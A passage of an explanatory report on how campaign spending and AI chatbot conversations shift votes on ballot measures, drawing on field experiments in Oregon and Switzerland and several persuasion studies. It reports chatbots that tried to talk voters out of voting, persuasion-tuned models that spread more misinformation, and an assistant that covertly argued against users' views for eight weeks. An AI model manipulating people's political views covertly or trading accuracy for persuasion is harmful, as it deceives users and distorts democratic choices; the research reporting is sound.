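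The early polls give some independent support. Of the 34 initiatives, 16 had more than twice as much money behind them as against them, and their average support fell from 55% in the first poll to 50% on election day. For the 11 with the opposite imbalance, it fell from 51% to 40%. Sponsors' money seems to have slowed the usual slide towards No without reversing it. This helps reconcile the new findings with the No side's general advantage. A dollar may have about the same effect for either campaign, but sponsors need theirs just to keep the support they already have.

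Some measures do gain support during the campaign. Proposition 71 of 2004, a $3 billion bond for stem cell research, had 45% in favour and 42% against in an early poll. Supporters spent $35 million and opponents less than $625,000, and it passed with 59.1% of the vote.

### A mailed guide in Oregon

The cleanest way to remove the bias from strategic spending is to choose at random who hears from a campaign. In 2008 a political group called Defend Oregon was preparing to mail households a guide to the twelve measures on the November ballot, supporting four and opposing eight. Rogers and Middleton worked with the group to turn the mailing into an experiment, reported in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (2012).

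Rogers and Middleton randomly divided 700 small and medium-sized precincts, the smallest areas for which Oregon reports results, into two sets. The group mailed guides to voters in 500 of them and to nobody in the other 200. The 700 precincts had 320,921 voters, about 18% of the state's electorate. Outside the experiment, the group mailed guides as planned, so most Oregon households received at least one. Rogers and Middleton then compared the official vote counts, so they didn't have to rely on what people told pollsters.

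The guides moved the margin between Yes and No in the intended direction on ten of the twelve measures, by between 2.5 and 6 points. They worked both on measures the group wanted to pass and on measures it wanted to defeat. The two exceptions were Measures 54 and 55, which hardly anyone opposed and which only one of the five versions of the guide mentioned.

Turnout did not change, and only one of the twelve measures showed even a slight sign that voters were less likely to leave it blank. The guides must therefore have changed how people voted. A five-point change in the margin means that about 2.5 of every 100 voters switched sides. Opponents of Switzerland's civilian service law would have needed a switch of that size in June 2026.

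Two of the Oregon measures failed by less than the guides' estimated effect, which was five to six points on each. Measure 61, on mandatory prison sentences for theft and drug crimes, failed by about two points. Measure 64, which would have penalised the use of money collected with public resources for political purposes, failed by one. Both would probably have passed without the guides. This assumes that the guides also reduced support in the larger precincts, which the experiment left out, though the effect there could have been weaker. A statewide average of about a fifth of the measured effect would have been enough to defeat Measure 64, and somewhat more than two-fifths would have been enough to defeat Measure 61.

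The mailing was also cheap. Assuming a cost of 75 cents per mailing, Rogers and Middleton estimated that each vote added to the margin on each measure cost $1.84. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so that is about $3.70 per person who switched. Another Oregon campaign that year tried to correct mistaken beliefs about a senator's position on abortion among voters who favoured abortion rights. It paid about $40 per vote added to the margin.

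Several things made the guide unusually effective. One piece of paper covered twelve decisions, many of them on subjects that voters rarely think about. Oregon votes by post, so people could fill in the ballot at home with the guide beside them. Most versions looked like neutral summaries, but the group sent a version about government waste and taxes to households it believed were conservative. Seven donors had supplied 80% of the group's budget for 2008. For a reader with little time, such a guide works much like an endorsement, but the reader can't easily tell from the page who is behind it.

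This is the most precise experiment on ballot measures, but it covers only one state on one day. An earlier trial by Lauren Keane and David Nickerson tested a campaign against five initiatives. It found lower support for all five but was too small to give exact figures.

### When parties take sides

Almost all of this evidence comes from American states. In Switzerland, advertisers also compete with recommendations from the government and the parties.

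In 1982 Hans Peter Hertig claimed that money could buy Swiss votes, based on simple correlations between newspaper advertisements and results in 40 votes. Hanspeter Kriesi later found weak effects after allowing for how close each vote was likely to be. Jaquet, Sciarini and Gava (2021), in *Can't buy me votes?*, re-ran Kriesi's analysis and found that the effect on the government's side appeared or disappeared with small changes in method. They then assembled more data, covering 323 national votes from 1981 to 2019, with results by canton for the 60 held since 2013.

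The researchers had no full accounts of campaign spending, so they counted newspaper advertisements and weighted them by readership. Swiss law bans political advertising on television and radio, which makes newspaper advertisements a better proxy for spending than they would otherwise be. To estimate how close a vote looked in advance, the researchers added up the electoral strength of all the parties that made the same recommendation as the government, a calculation any campaign manager could also have made before deciding what to spend.

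Even after this adjustment, only the challengers' advertising seemed to work in the national data. The data by canton, which include local party recommendations and many more newspapers, showed an effect for both sides. An additional 1,000 francs of advertising in a canton gained the government's side 0.05 points and the challengers 0.09. The government's side spent an average of 41,000 francs per canton and the challengers 16,100, so each additional franc may have had more effect for the challengers because they spent less. The pattern was the same for initiatives and referendums.

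Party support mattered far more than advertising. On the canton-level estimates, the government's side would gain a little under one point by doubling its advertising and lose about four if a party with a fifth of the electorate withdrew its support. Doubling advertising can be very expensive, while a party can change its position at a single congress. The larger effect of party support fits the general finding that well-known party positions leave less room for persuasion. However, the researchers could only observe which coalitions formed, not assign them at random, and a party may desert the government because its voters already dislike the proposal.

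### How far opposing campaigns cancel out

The estimates are easier to compare as changes in one side's share of the vote, which means halving the figures for margins.

| Study | Votes covered | Change in the campaign | Gain for the side that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratmann | 18 Californian measures, 2000–2004 | 100 more television advertisements in a county | 1.2 points (supporters), 0.6 (opponents) |
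| Aspuru and Navarro | 50 American measures, 2010–2020 | 2,200 to 2,800 more net television advertisements | 1.1 to 1.2 points |
| De Figueiredo and colleagues | 102 fairly close Californian measures, 1976–2004 | $100,000 more, in 1982–84 dollars | About 0.25 points |
| Rogers and Middleton | 12 Oregon measures, 2008 | One or two mailed guides to most households | 1.2 to 3 points on ten measures, none clear on two |
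| Jaquet and colleagues | 60 Swiss votes, 2013–2019 | 1,000 francs more newspaper advertising in a canton | 0.05 points (government's side), 0.09 (challengers) |

All five studies find that both sides can gain votes by campaigning, so the older belief that Yes spending is wasted was probably wrong. Which side gains more for the same money varies between studies. Supporters did in Stratmann's data, opponents had a slight edge in the data of de Figueiredo and colleagues, and in the border counties each opposing advertisement seemed to have about twice the effect of a supporting one. The size of the gains varies less, with a substantial extra effort by one side typically adding one to three points. That is enough to decide a close vote but far too little to pass an unpopular proposal.

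When both sides make that effort, most of the effect cancels out. Taken literally, Stratmann's figures imply that an average set of supporting advertisements adds about five points to the Yes vote and an average set of opposing ones takes away about one, for a net gain of four. The vote-share coefficients of de Figueiredo and colleagues imply much larger effects for campaigns of average size, about 18 points for Yes and 14 for No, but the net gain is again about four. Neither calculation is very reliable, because both extend an estimate for small changes to a campaign that spent nothing. They do show how two large campaigns can have a small net effect on the result, so a small effect doesn't prove that voters ignored them.

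Spending by the two sides can cancel out only if both have money, and often one has much more. In the 2025 campaign over California's congressional districts, supporters of Proposition 50 had raised $121.9 million shortly before the vote, compared with $44.4 million for opponents (Ballotpedia 2025), and the measure passed. Supporters of ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, outraised their opponents by a wider ratio in 2024, with $76.7 million to $4.5 million (Ballotpedia 2025). Voters in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon still rejected it.

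The guides in the Oregon experiment had an effect even though they arrived in the middle of an expensive election season, on top of whatever other groups were sending. But opponents had no particular reason to reply to a mailing they may not have known about, and any reply they broadcast across the state would have reached precincts with and without guides alike. The experiment therefore measures what a message adds when nobody answers it specifically. The lasting gain might have been much smaller if an opponent had noticed and mailed a guide of its own.

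### If persuasion becomes cheaper

An AI system that can argue with voters lets a campaign get more persuasion for the same money. If only one side uses it, the effect is like that of any other spending advantage. If both sides do, the outcome depends on how quickly the returns diminish. The studies make different assumptions about this, and the differences matter a good deal.

De Figueiredo and colleagues assumed that a campaign's effect grows with the square root of its spending. If the price of a given amount of persuasion fell by three-quarters, every campaign could afford four times as much. Each campaign's effect would double, and so would the lead that the richer side gets from its money, even though both sides have the same technology. Jaquet and colleagues assumed logarithmic returns, where each doubling adds the same amount. A fourfold increase would then add equally to both sides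 and leave the result unchanged. Both assumptions are reasonable for the volumes that campaigns have bought so far. Nobody knows which is more accurate at volumes that no campaign could previously afford, where voters may lose patience before campaigns run out of money.

On either curve, the first dollars spent affect the result most. Cheaper persuasion should therefore help small groups that could never afford television advertising, including citizens who want to oppose a well-funded industry. That would weaken the link between wealth and influence. It would also allow people who previously had no means of campaigning to do so, including some whom voters would not want to hear from.

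Cheap persuasion could change results most on measures that currently have no campaign on either side. Of the 30 statewide measures on American ballots in 2025, only 13 attracted any contributions for or against, by Ballotpedia's count, and Proposition 50 alone accounted for 93% of the money. Many of the other 17 were presumably uncontroversial, like the two Oregon measures that passed with more than 70% and that the guides did not move. But a measure can also look uncontroversial because nobody with money has noticed it. On such a measure, a few thousand dollars' worth of persuasion might be the only campaign voters see.

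## What conversations with AI do to opinions on policy

In the week before the American election of November 2024, 501 people from Massachusetts each had a short conversation with a chatbot. Most of them discussed Question 4, a measure on their own ballot that would have legalised several natural psychedelic drugs under state licensing. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment alongside three larger ones on candidates. The Massachusetts experiment is small, but it is the closest of the four to what a voter faces when deciding on a law.

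### A ballot measure in Massachusetts

Lin and colleagues explained the measure to participants, then asked them to rate their position from 0 (strongly No) to 100 (strongly Yes) and write down their reasons. The researchers randomly assigned people between 20 and 80 to talk with a chatbot that argued for Yes or one that argued for No. People below 20 got either the Yes chatbot or a control chatbot that tried to convince them that cats are better than dogs. People above 80 got either the No chatbot or the control chatbot. Strong opponents and supporters didn't get a chatbot that agreed with them because they could hardly move further in that direction. After the conversation, everyone rated their position again.

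The persuading chatbots received each participant's written reasons and were told to tailor their arguments to those reasons and keep each answer short, ideally under 200 words. Their instructions did not mention accuracy, although the cat chatbot's instructions ruled out false statements.

| Starting position | People | Comparison | Difference afterwards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents (below 20) | 99 | Yes chatbot against cats | 14.8 points towards Yes (6.0 to 23.7) |
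| In between (20 to 80) | 193 | Yes chatbot against No chatbot | 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strong supporters (above 80) | 209 | No chatbot against cats | 5.6 points towards No (2.3 to 8.9) |

The 22.7-point difference is between people who had heard the case for Yes and people who had heard the case for No, so it combines the effects of two chatbots. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 11 points. There is no way to check this, because nobody in this group had a control conversation about cats.

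The Yes chatbot moved strong opponents more than twice as far as the No chatbot moved strong supporters, which seems to conflict with the idea that defeating a proposal is easier than passing one. According to the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper, Lin and colleagues originally speculated about this difference, then deleted the passage because the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests they had run. One group had only 99 people, so the difference may well be due to chance.

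The conversations also changed opinions beyond Question 4. General support for legal psychedelics moved about as far as support for Question 4, and in the middle group, support for legalising drugs in general differed by 8.9 points between users of the two chatbots. Opinions on cannabis did not move detectably. Massachusetts had legalised cannabis by popular vote in 2016, so most participants had probably made up their minds about it years earlier. Psychedelics were much less familiar, and opinions should be easiest to move on unfamiliar measures like Question 4.

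The sample also supported the proposal much more than the state's voters did. Strong supporters in the sample outnumbered strong opponents by two to one, yet about 57% of Massachusetts voters rejected Question 4 a few days later. The effects within each group may still be roughly right, but we could learn little about the electorate from an average over all 501 people.

Lin and colleagues report neither vote intentions nor a follow-up for Question 4. Evidence on whether the conversations would have changed votes, or for how long, has to come from the candidate experiments.

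### The same method with candidates

The largest of these took place in August and September 2024, when 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Before the 2025 national elections, Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada, on Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, on Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. They measured preferences on a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other) and asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows the gap between people who had talked with opposing chatbots that followed the standard instructions.

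| Experiment | People | Gap on the 0–100 scale | Gap in the share intending to vote for each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 3.1 (Harris), 2.2 (Trump) |
| Canada | 766 | 10.0 points | 8.4 (Carney), 9.8 (Poilievre) |
| Poland | 523 | 9.9 points | 9.5 (Trzaskowski), 6.3 (Nawrocki) |

The 22.7 points from Massachusetts are far larger than these figures, but the comparison exaggerates the ballot experiment's relative effect. Its middle group contained only people without a strong view, while the candidate experiments included committed supporters, many of them already at 0 or 100. Some of the difference is probably real, though. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts had little effect. Political scientists found the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar questions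 in popular votes long before chatbots existed.

The American chatbots also encouraged people who favoured their candidate to vote and tried to talk the others out of voting, for example by pointing out that one vote would not change the result. The encouragement raised people's stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, but the discouragement had no detectable effect. On this evidence, chatbots are better at changing opinions or mobilising supporters than at dissuading opponents from voting.

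Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again after an average of 41 days, and 84% responded. They estimated that 34% of the initial effect on candidate preference remained, or 25% on the cautious assumption that everyone who failed to respond had returned to their old opinion. Both figures come from an unusual method. The researchers checked whether people who had changed their answers during the conversation still held their new position, rather than comparing the two groups at the follow-up. This method also counts changes from people who would have answered slightly differently the second time without any persuasion. A direct comparison of the groups gave a similar estimate, 26%, but the remaining effect was small enough to be within the margin of error.

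Better evidence on persistence comes from Britain, where *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect on opinions remained after a month. If that holds for ballot measures, a conversation just before someone fills in the ballot has two to three times the effect of one a month earlier.

### What the reviewers objected to

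One anonymous referee doubted whether people on survey platforms resemble voters, since someone who agrees to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Lin and colleagues accepted this and added a warning to the paper. In their exploratory analysis, effects were larger among people who trusted AI and smaller among people involved in politics, with some signs that they were also smaller among older people. People who take part in popular votes tend to be older and more interested in politics than non-voters, so the effect on actual voters is probably smaller than on the sample.

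The same referee asked the researchers to correct for having tested so many outcomes. Lin and colleagues at first replied that they didn't need to, since they had registered their main hypotheses in advance. After a second request they added the correction, and nearly all their conclusions stood. Small groups still made some estimates in the Massachusetts experiment imprecise, and the interval for strong opponents runs from 6 to almost 24 points.

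Another referee asked what it means when someone moves from 100 to 98, since that person has conceded something to the chatbot but will vote exactly as before. Lin and colleagues answered with the vote intentions in the table above, which had moved by roughly as much as the scale. This answers the objection well for the three elections, though it rests on what people said they would do. The researchers had told American participants about the persuasion before election day to avoid affecting real votes. The objection still stands for Question 4, where the effects were largest.

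### Why a shift on the scale is not a shift in votes

A ballot offers only two answers, so a shift in opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 may not change a person's vote. The number of votes a given shift changes depends on how many people start close to the point where they would switch from No to Yes.

How many votes a chatbot changes depends partly on how many voters start just short of voting Yes. Suppose support for a measure is scored from 0 to 100, everyone above 50 votes Yes, everyone below 50 votes No, and a chatbot moves voters ten points towards Yes. Only those who started between 40 and 50 would change their vote. On an obscure measure, opinions might be spread evenly between 30 and 70, and 25 of every 100 voters would switch. If opinions were spread evenly across the whole scale, ten would. On an issue people have argued about for decades, 45 of every 100 voters might be at around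 10, another 45 at around 90, and the other ten spread evenly between 20 and 80, in which case fewer than two would switch. An experimenter would report an effect of about ten points in all three cases.

The average also doesn't show who moved. The published coefficients put average support among strong opponents in Massachusetts somewhere between 7 and 14 for those who had talked about cats, and between 22 and 29 for those who had talked with the Yes chatbot. If each of them had moved by the same 15 points, hardly any would have crossed the middle, and almost no votes in this group would change. The average would be the same if about one in five had moved from 10 to 85 and the rest had stayed put, but then about a fifth of the group's votes would change.

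For the middle group, which made up 39% of the sample, it is possible to estimate roughly how many people changed sides. If they were spread evenly between 20 and 80, and the Yes chatbot accounted for half of the gap, about seven of every 100 people in the whole sample would have crossed the midpoint by the end of the conversation. That would be a remarkable result for a few minutes of text, several times what a campaign usually gains from a large advertising advantage. But the figure is a guess that depends on those two assumptions, and it applies only if everyone has the conversation and nobody hears a counterargument.

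Most research on AI persuasion is less direct evidence about votes, because it measures how much people agree with a statement of opinion, and people can agree without voting Yes, as with the Swiss population cap. Researchers often report differences on these agreement scales in "percentage points", which makes them sound like changes in votes. Below, "points" means points on the scale unless the text mentions votes.

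### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Lin and colleagues first addressed this question by looking at which of 27 rhetorical techniques appeared in the more successful conversations. The referees pointed out that this shows only a correlation, and that the chatbots had been instructed to be polite and factual, so it was unsurprising that they were. Lin and colleagues ran the Canadian and Polish experiments partly in response. In both, they told some chatbots not to use specific facts and evidence. The gap between the opposing chatbots shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, chatbots with no instructions about how to persuade did about as well as those with detailed ones, and used much the same techniques.

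A referee called the instruction to avoid facts "lobotomizing". The criticism is partly fair, since the examples in the supplement compare Carney to a seasoned captain in turbulent waters and the economy to a garden. The result shows that evidence is more persuasive than vague metaphor, but not that it would be more persuasive than a well-told story about a real person.

Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British participants each talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with statements before and after. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation, so the measured effects, unlike the gaps above, are those of a single chatbot.

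Conversations with AI moved opinion more than AI-written messages did. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. With the larger GPT-4.5, a message moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 10.5.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but the gains were modest. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's basic training was associated with an extra 1.6 points. How developers refine a model after that stage could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be equal in size, differed by about 3 points. The newer one was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is probably several times larger.

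Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Teaching them to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no clear difference. Adding a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, made them more persuasive. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. Openly available models shifted opinions by 7.3 points without this method, and it added another 2.3. It also made a model small enough to run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models. So a campaign committee, or anyone else with some technical skill, would not need the cooperation of a large AI company to build a persuasive chatbot.

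The instructions given to a chatbot also affected how persuasive it was. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to supply information worked best, moving opinions 2.3 points more than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Chatbots that made more checkable factual claims in a conversation, which the researchers call information density, tended to persuade more.

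Personal data increased persuasion less than many people had feared. Giving a model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and party, made it 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than one point. Lin and colleagues likewise found no clear loss of persuasion in Poland when they told chatbots to make arguments that would appeal to everyone. But even a chatbot without such data can respond to what a person has just typed, and that may be most of the personalisation needed to persuade them.

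Two earlier American studies agree with these findings on personal data but not on conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The studies tested controversial issues on which many Americans have firm views, which may have left little room for any format to do better. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the larger experiment and found that conversation was more persuasive with two different models, so their result is the safer guide.

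*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an estimate by Hackenburg and colleagues that a chatbot with every persuasive feature maximized at once could move opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had initially disagreed. Vargiu and Nai, who had reviewed the paper by Lin and colleagues, compare such figures with a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point for the effect of political advertising on votes. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the chatbot figures measure agreement minutes after a conversation, while the advertising figure measures choices in elections. In their replies to the referees, Lin and colleagues conceded that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the United States.

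### More persuasion, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by chatbots and found that both the training and the instructions that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most informative chatbots also gave the most misinformation.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. In the American candidate experiment, the chatbots arguing for Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy on a 100-point scale than those arguing for Harris, but were no more persuasive. Lin and colleagues also found no link between accuracy and persuasiveness across conversations. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior author of both papers, said it's "not like lies are more compelling than truth". More likely, a model pushed to make many claims runs out of well-supported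 ones and turns to weaker ones, which also sound like evidence to a listener who cannot check them.

The Massachusetts chatbots' claims had a median accuracy of 90 out of 100, with no significant difference between the Yes and No sides, yet the chatbots still produced some of the largest persuasive effects in the paper. A campaign that insisted on accuracy might lose some persuasive power but could keep much of it.

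Another AI model with internet access produced these accuracy scores. Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 articles that professional fact-checkers had rated, and its ratings agreed more closely with the fact-checkers' average than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But on political arguments it sometimes confused error with opinion. It gave zero to a passage praising Harris's openness, mainly because the passage was biased and hard to check. It gave 95 to an argument against a tax on unrealised capital gains, while noting that the argument was one-sided. A voter could get a lopsided view of the tax from the second passage without reading anything false.

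For ballot measures, choosing which true facts to present may matter more than making up false ones. In most campaigns, both sides have enough true facts to fill a nine-minute conversation, and an initiative's text usually contains at least one clause that sounds alarming out of context.

### Newer models and human experts

The models in the 2025 papers are now well out of date. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, March 2026) used 19,145 participants to compare seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models moved opinion more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

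They also found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models substantially less persuasive. This complicates the link between facts and persuasion. Some models may already offer about as much evidence as readers will take in, so that asking for more makes their arguments read like lectures. Whatever the reason, campaigners and regulators need to retest methods that worked on the models of early 2025 on each new model.

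*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026 by Hackenburg and a team at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared these chatbots with skilled people. AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Someone who only wants to please the experimenter or be polite to the chatbot has less reason to give away money than to move a slider on a survey, so it is no longer plausible to dismiss the survey results as mere politeness. But giving money once is different from voting against one's party, and canvassers for a ballot measure have advantages that text on a screen lacks, such as being a neighbour.

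### Persuasion that nobody notices

Most of these experiments tested persuasion in a single conversation about one subject. A company, or someone who had tampered with its product, could also slant an assistant that people use every day for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Whenever a particular economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

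Secrecy alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In Lin and colleagues' American candidate experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and explained its real purpose only afterwards, yet the conversations still persuaded people. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which is wrong for this experiment. The difference more likely arises because a remark about economic policy in the middle of some other task gets little attention, and most people seldom ask an assistant about any one policy. In an open argument, the chatbot can answer each objection as it arises and keep adding evidence.

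The 21 points would also fade. If about a third remained after a month, as in the earlier experiments, the effect of an open conversation would still be seven times that of eight weeks of covert remarks. A persuasive conversation that voters agree to have is therefore the more promising way to win a popular vote, and the main obstacle is getting them to agree.

The covert result is only partly reassuring, because it covers one policy and a chatbot that discussed it only after users raised the subject. An assistant that brought up a ballot measure unprompted in the week ballots arrived might be more persuasive, though users would be more likely to notice. Voters also regularly ask about a measure shortly before they vote. Someone who asks an assistant to explain Question 4 has chosen the subject, is paying attention and may have no firm view. That exchange is much closer to the open conversation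 than to eight weeks of passing remarks.

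## How much AI persuasion could reach a ballot result

In a persuasion experiment, everyone in the treatment group talks with the chatbot, and researchers usually ask for their opinions minutes later. In a real campaign, most voters would never start the conversation, some of those who did would not vote for weeks, and the other side would be campaigning too. A simple formula takes account of these differences:

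Change in Yes share = (reach × effect × persistence) for the Yes side − (reach × effect × persistence) for the No side

Reach is the share of voters who have a persuasive conversation with one side's chatbot. Effect is how many percentage points the conversation would add to that side's share of those people's votes if they voted immediately afterwards. Persistence is the share of that effect that remains when they fill in their ballots. If the Yes side reaches 10% of voters, moves their votes by 8 points and keeps half of that, the overall Yes share rises by 0.4 points. Because the terms multiply, even a very persuasive chatbot changes the result little if few people talk to it. The formula leaves out turnout and people who repeat a chatbot's arguments to their families.

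### Evidence for the three terms

The closest evidence on votes comes from the candidate experiments by Lin and colleagues. Assuming that opposing chatbots were equally persuasive, each chatbot moved vote intentions by roughly three to five points in Canada and Poland and by one or two in the United States. Studies of policy questions often find larger effects. When Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared newer models, a conversation raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents by 20 points, and opposition to a higher minimum wage by 14. These figures probably overstate the effect on votes, because the researchers divided people into supporters and everyone else, so a person who moved from indifference to mild agreement counted as much as a convert from the other side.

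*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a smaller average effect of 3.5 points when the researchers told models to argue a side, and no detectable effect without that instruction. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, which is some evidence that chatbots influence more than stated opinions.

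Ten points is therefore a generous assumption for a real ballot. If 52.5% of the people a chatbot reached had planned to vote Yes, a ten-point drop would mean that almost one in five of those Yes voters switched after a single conversation.

A second experiment found persistence close to the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation about college fees immediately raised support by about 13 points, of which about 5 (38%) remained five weeks later. On a finer scale averaging three immigration questions, 57% remained. Assuming that a third of the effect lasts for a month is therefore slightly low. These studies provide little evidence about what remains after a week, which matters because many people vote by post at different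 times before the official day.

The best comparison for the reach of AI persuasion is the reach of the sources that Swiss voters already use. In a gfs.bern survey after the June 2026 vote, 85% of voters said they had used the official booklet, 73% television programmes about the vote, 62% campaign newspapers or flyers, 42% social media and 35% the government's voting app. The survey had no category for chatbots. Some people may have counted a flyer they only glanced at, whereas a persuasive conversation with a chatbot takes several minutes.

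### Reversing the civilian service law

The Swiss civilian service law passed that day with 52.5%, so its opponents needed to lower the Yes share by just over 2.5 points. Suppose only they had a chatbot, and it lowered the Yes share among the voters it talked to by 10 points. If every conversation happened just before the person voted, the opponents would have had to reach about 25% of voters, because 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If the conversations happened a month earlier and only a third of the effect lasted, they would have had to reach about 75%.

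Reaching 25% would have required an audience about seven-tenths the size of the voting app's, and reaching 75% an audience slightly larger than that of television programmes about the vote.

The table shows the same calculation with smaller effects and with an opposing chatbot that is equally persuasive but reaches only 10% of voters. "Impossible" means that reaching every voter would not have been enough.

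| Assumed effect on votes | Reach needed just before the vote | Reach needed if a third of the effect lasts | Reach needed just before the vote if the other side reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 75% | 35% |
| 5 points | 50% | Impossible | 60% |
| 3.5 points | 71% | Impossible | 81% |
| 1 point | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Only the 2.5-point target comes from the actual vote. The effects, their persistence and the other side's reach are assumptions, and the estimate is very sensitive to them. If the effect were 5 points and a third of it lasted, a campaign that talked with every voter in the country would move the vote by only 1.7 points.

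The formula also treats the people a chatbot reaches as typical voters, but they probably would not be. gfs.bern found that 41% of voters who got their information mainly online voted for the civilian service law, compared with 59% of those who relied mainly on print, television and radio. Age may explain part of the difference, since younger voters rejected the law more often. If chatbot users resemble the online group, most of them already opposed the law. To move that group 10 points further towards No, a chatbot would have had to change the minds of about a quarter of the group's Yes voters. The law's supporters would have had more voters in that group to win over.

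### When both sides have a chatbot

If both sides had reached 25% of voters at the same time, with equally persuasive chatbots, the law would still have passed with 52.5%. Many people might have voted differently, but their changes would have cancelled out.

Timing could upset this balance. Opponents who reached 75% of voters a month before the vote would gain 2.5 points, and supporters could cancel that gain by reaching 25% in the last few days. Each side therefore has a reason to wait, but a campaign that waits too long misses everyone who has already voted by post.

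The two sides may also reach different people. Someone who favours a law is more likely to open a chatbot offered by its supporters, who gain no vote from that conversation. If most people choose the side they already agree with, both campaigns will have smaller effects than experiments suggest, because researchers assign people to a chatbot whether or not they would have chosen it. Voters who talk with both chatbots are less of a problem for the formula, since strong opposing arguments largely cancelled out in Chong and Druckman's experiment.

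As with advertising, a campaign can offset its rival's AI persuasion only if it has the money and knows there is something to answer. It can see an advertisement for its rival's chatbot but not the conversations people have with it, so it may not learn of a misleading argument until after the vote.

### What "$48 per voter" means

AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), which reports on a study by Chen and colleagues published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science. The original 2025 version of the study gives a range of $48 to $74 and includes the researchers' calculation.

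"Per voter" means per additional supporter about a month later, compared with no campaign, not per person who talks with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that every 100 conversations produce five lasting supporters, as in their survey experiment on college fees, so each additional supporter costs as much as 20 conversations. That supporter adds a vote only if the person votes accordingly.

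The researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk with the chatbot:

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per additional supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the AI model cost about five cents per conversation, so nearly all the money went on getting people to talk. The advertising figures count anyone who sent the chatbot even one message, whereas the typical participant in the survey experiment behind the five-point effect took four turns and typed about 100 words. Counting only people who sent at least two messages raises the cost with the $1 offer from $53 to about $73.

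The $100 figure for traditional methods, which is for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip, is even less certain. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. They also assumed a price of $50 per thousand views, based on what campaign professionals said they had paid in 2024, although Google's figures were between $2.70 and $8.10. If they had used the median answer and kept the $50 price, traditional advertising would cost about $7 per additional supporter, far less than the chatbots.

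The researchers did not reduce the chatbot's effect. Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because people who answer a chatbot are paying attention and people waiting for a video to start may not be. But judging from the transcripts, people who came through the Meta advertisements seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than the paid survey participants. The study therefore usefully estimates the cost of starting a conversation, but it does not establish that AI is the cheaper way to win votes.

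Chatbots should compare better as models improve. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found chatbots and campaign advertisements about equally persuasive. A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le reported an effect of 20 points for newer chatbots on the college-fees question, against 13.5 for a video advertisement. If the same share of the effect lasts, the cost per additional supporter falls to between $31 and $47. That is still several times the cost of Oregon's mailed guides, which was about $3.70 per changed vote in 2008, and the guides did not need anyone to agree to a conversation.

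### Pricing the Swiss example

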